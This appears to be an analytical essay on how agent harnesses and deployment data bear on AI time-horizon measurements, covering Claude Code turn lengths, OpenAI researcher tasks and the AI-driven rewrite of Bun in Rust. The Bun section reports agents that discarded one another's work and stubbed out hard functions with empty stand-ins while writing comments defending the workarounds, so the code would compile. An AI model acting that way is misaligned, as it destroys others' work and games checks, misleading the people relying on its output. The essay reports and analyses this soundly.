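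Existing evidence does not settle how much compaction helps on long software tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in METR's scaffold with compaction than in its main scaffold, but METR had spent little time refining the one with compaction. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree over 14 hours in a plain harness with compaction, but that result alone cannot show whether the model needed it. A direct test would run one model on long tasks with known human times, keeping the loop, tools and total tokens the same. One version would drop old messages, another would compact them, and a third would compact them and also have a memory file. Comparing success rates at each task length would show whether the benefit grows once the work no longer fits in one context window.

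## What records from deployed agents show

People already give commercial agents work far too long for one context window, and some have published the results. These records cover jobs that no benchmark includes, done in the product itself with the user's own files, permissions and supervision. They can reveal successes we would not expect from a measured horizon, or failures on work that should be easy. But the model, product, tasks and users usually all change together, so the records rarely show how much the harness contributed.

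### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with agents in Claude Code and in other companies' software that calls Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation involves the model's capabilities.

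Turn length is a poor substitute for a time horizon in other ways too. Suppose Claude Code repairs the theatre's booking system, a five-hour job for a new engineer, in 40 minutes of running time and stops three times to ask for permission. METR would count a five-hour task, while Anthropic's data would contain four turns of about ten minutes each. An agent that repeated failed fixes for 40 minutes without pausing, then gave up, would produce a longer turn than the one that succeeded. Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic's Fast Mode makes Claude Opus 4.6 2.5 times faster, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes with no change in ability.

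Anthropic warns against comparing its figures directly with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It still argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Smooth growth suggests that something besides new models contributed, such as growing trust or product improvements, but it does not show that agents would have succeeded if users had left them alone for longer.

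Anthropic's data on its own staff are more useful here because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest category of internal tasks doubled, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged the outcomes. Opus 4.5 and a major Claude Code update both came out in November, so either could have caused the improvement. Fewer interventions also may not mean proportionally less human work. A co-author of the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR, expects more capable agents to fail in more complex ways that take people longer to sort out.

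Some of the stops are permission requests, which Claude Code makes before every action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Other stops occur because the agent needs something only the user has. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to ask the user to choose between approaches and 12% of the time to get missing credentials or access. In about a third of human interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. METR's tasks are self-contained and require none of this, so the same agent could work alone for longer in METR's tests than in an office.

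Usage data also cover work unlike METR's tasks. Software engineering accounts for only about half of the tool requests that Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, so a horizon measured on software may be a poor guide to some of the non-software work.

### Success on OpenAI researchers' own tasks

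OpenAI's September figures are closer to a time-horizon measurement because they group researchers' tasks by the estimated time a person would need. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded at each task. Success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July 2026. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

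The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads these data as showing that the 80% horizon without human help stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes him as arguing that AI can still automate only short chunks of AI research. OpenAI's text does not state a horizon, but it announces an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's reading, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI does not claim that it succeeds 80% of the time.

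METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 25 minutes. The two numbers are defined differently, so comparing them directly does not show that OpenAI's agents were less reliable in July 2026 than GPT-5 had been a year earlier.

If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a job listed at 15 minutes might take an hour for one of METR's contractors, who start without that background. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and excluding them could raise or lower the success rate depending on how many had failed. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI reports that they handed over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each time group also became harder, success rates could stay flat while the agents improved.

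How human help is counted probably matters most. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that agents succeed on 60% of tasks of a given length and had human help in half of those successes. The success rate is 60% if the helped successes count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. The rate without anyone present would be between the two, as long as help never made things worse. On METR's curves, those two rates imply time horizons that differ by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-5 and 8.5 for Opus 4.5.

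An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this choice. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt about 9% of turns. If interruptions were independent, about 25% of three-turn jobs would include at least one. If every such job counted as a failure, even an agent that never made a mistake would fall short of 80%. Some interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes, such as when users change the requirements. Naam's figure may therefore reflect how often researchers step in as much as how often agents need them to. His broader point still has some support, since OpenAI itself says agents need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

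The October success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, based on the curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. That is about a fifth of the 11.3 hours METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule. Here too, differences in tasks and human times could account for much of the gap.

OpenAI's data cannot show how much Codex helped, because OpenAI gives no results for the same tasks in another harness. Some of the improvement over the year could also come from larger budgets instead of better models or a better harness. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices in mid-August, and about four times as much in October. Agents were also running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

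### Speed-ups that staff report

A METR review of Anthropic, published in November 2026, gives a reason to be cautious about programmers' own impressions of how much AI speeds them up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

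According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

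Neither the 12 nor the 1.9 can be converted into a time horizon. METR's author explains that linking horizons to research speed would require data on how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. The review also found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of the reported benefit therefore comes from people working with AI, which METR's horizons do not measure.

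### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Large individual projects can show what a production harness makes possible under intensive use. One of the best documented is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, and its creator wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

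*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a rewrite done in Claude Code with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work took 11 days in May, from the start until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner used about 50 dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature, to run many agents in loops. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for bugs and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, which made them less likely to share the first agent's mistakes. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

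Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. The full translation then produced code that did not work at all, with about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests, cutting the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23 in two days.

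Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At METR's figure of 167 working hours a month, that is about 6,000 hours, hundreds of times the longest horizon that METR trusted its suite to measure. But most of the work could run in parallel, so it does not count as one long task. The 6,000 hours average about four per file, which is within Opus 4.5's measured horizon. Some of the work did involve the whole program, such as reorganising code with circular dependencies. Even so, the port is better evidence that a harness can coordinate many jobs of a few hours each than that the model has a horizon of 6,000 hours.

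The port also used far more tokens than a time-horizon evaluation allows. Excluding text the models reread from a cache, it used about 6.6 billion, over 800 times METR's budget for one run of Opus 4.5. The whole job would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

Like the programs in MirrorCode, Bun was well suited to automatic checking. The agents had the original code to follow and a test suite that made more than a million checks and worked in either language. The port passed the suite but still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. One occurred because the original code updated data inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke for users.

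The account lacks much of what an experiment would need. Nobody ported Bun without AI, so the human time is Sumner's guess. He did not expect the trial to work, and he would have been less likely to publish an account if it had failed. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He did not try the port in a rival product or a plain loop, which is the most important gap for judging the effect of harnesses. He says that without Claude Code he would have had to write his own harness, which suggests that it saved him that work but not that only Claude Code could have produced the result.

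Other projects at Anthropic suggest that Bun was not a single lucky case. In a guide to code migrations, Anthropic says that individual developers used Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and dynamic workflows to move ten code packages to new languages in a month. The packages ranged from tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of migrations that developers attempted and abandoned.

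### Changes to the software around the same model

Sumner reports changing the agents' instructions during the project. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the code began using commands that hid or discarded one another's work. He had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands, and the translation could continue. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

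These are useful examples of a small change in instructions making a large practical difference, but they are not measurements. Sumner does not count the failures before and after each change, and the agents were moving on to different work. The first problem arose only because so many agents were sharing files, so the rule partly fixed a problem that the harness's own design had caused.

Since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June, Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun. Willison (2026) found a then-unreleased Bun version number in his own installation, which supports this. The median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, a difference that doesn't matter in a five-hour task, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The lack of complaints makes a large loss of quality unlikely, but users could easily miss a change of a few percentage points in the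 agent's success rate.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because people adapt to the change. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, its teams cut the computing power they allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models by 59.2%, and increased their allocation to other models enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Customers might likewise switch models when a harness update makes one awkward to use. Comparing average success before and after the update would then mix the effect of the harness with the effect of switching models.

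Comparing users who choose different settings has a similar problem. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, so a higher success rate in those sessions might come from their experience. A vendor could avoid both problems by randomly assigning users to the old or new version of its harness, keeping the model fixed, and comparing how many tasks each group finished and how much human time the tasks took.
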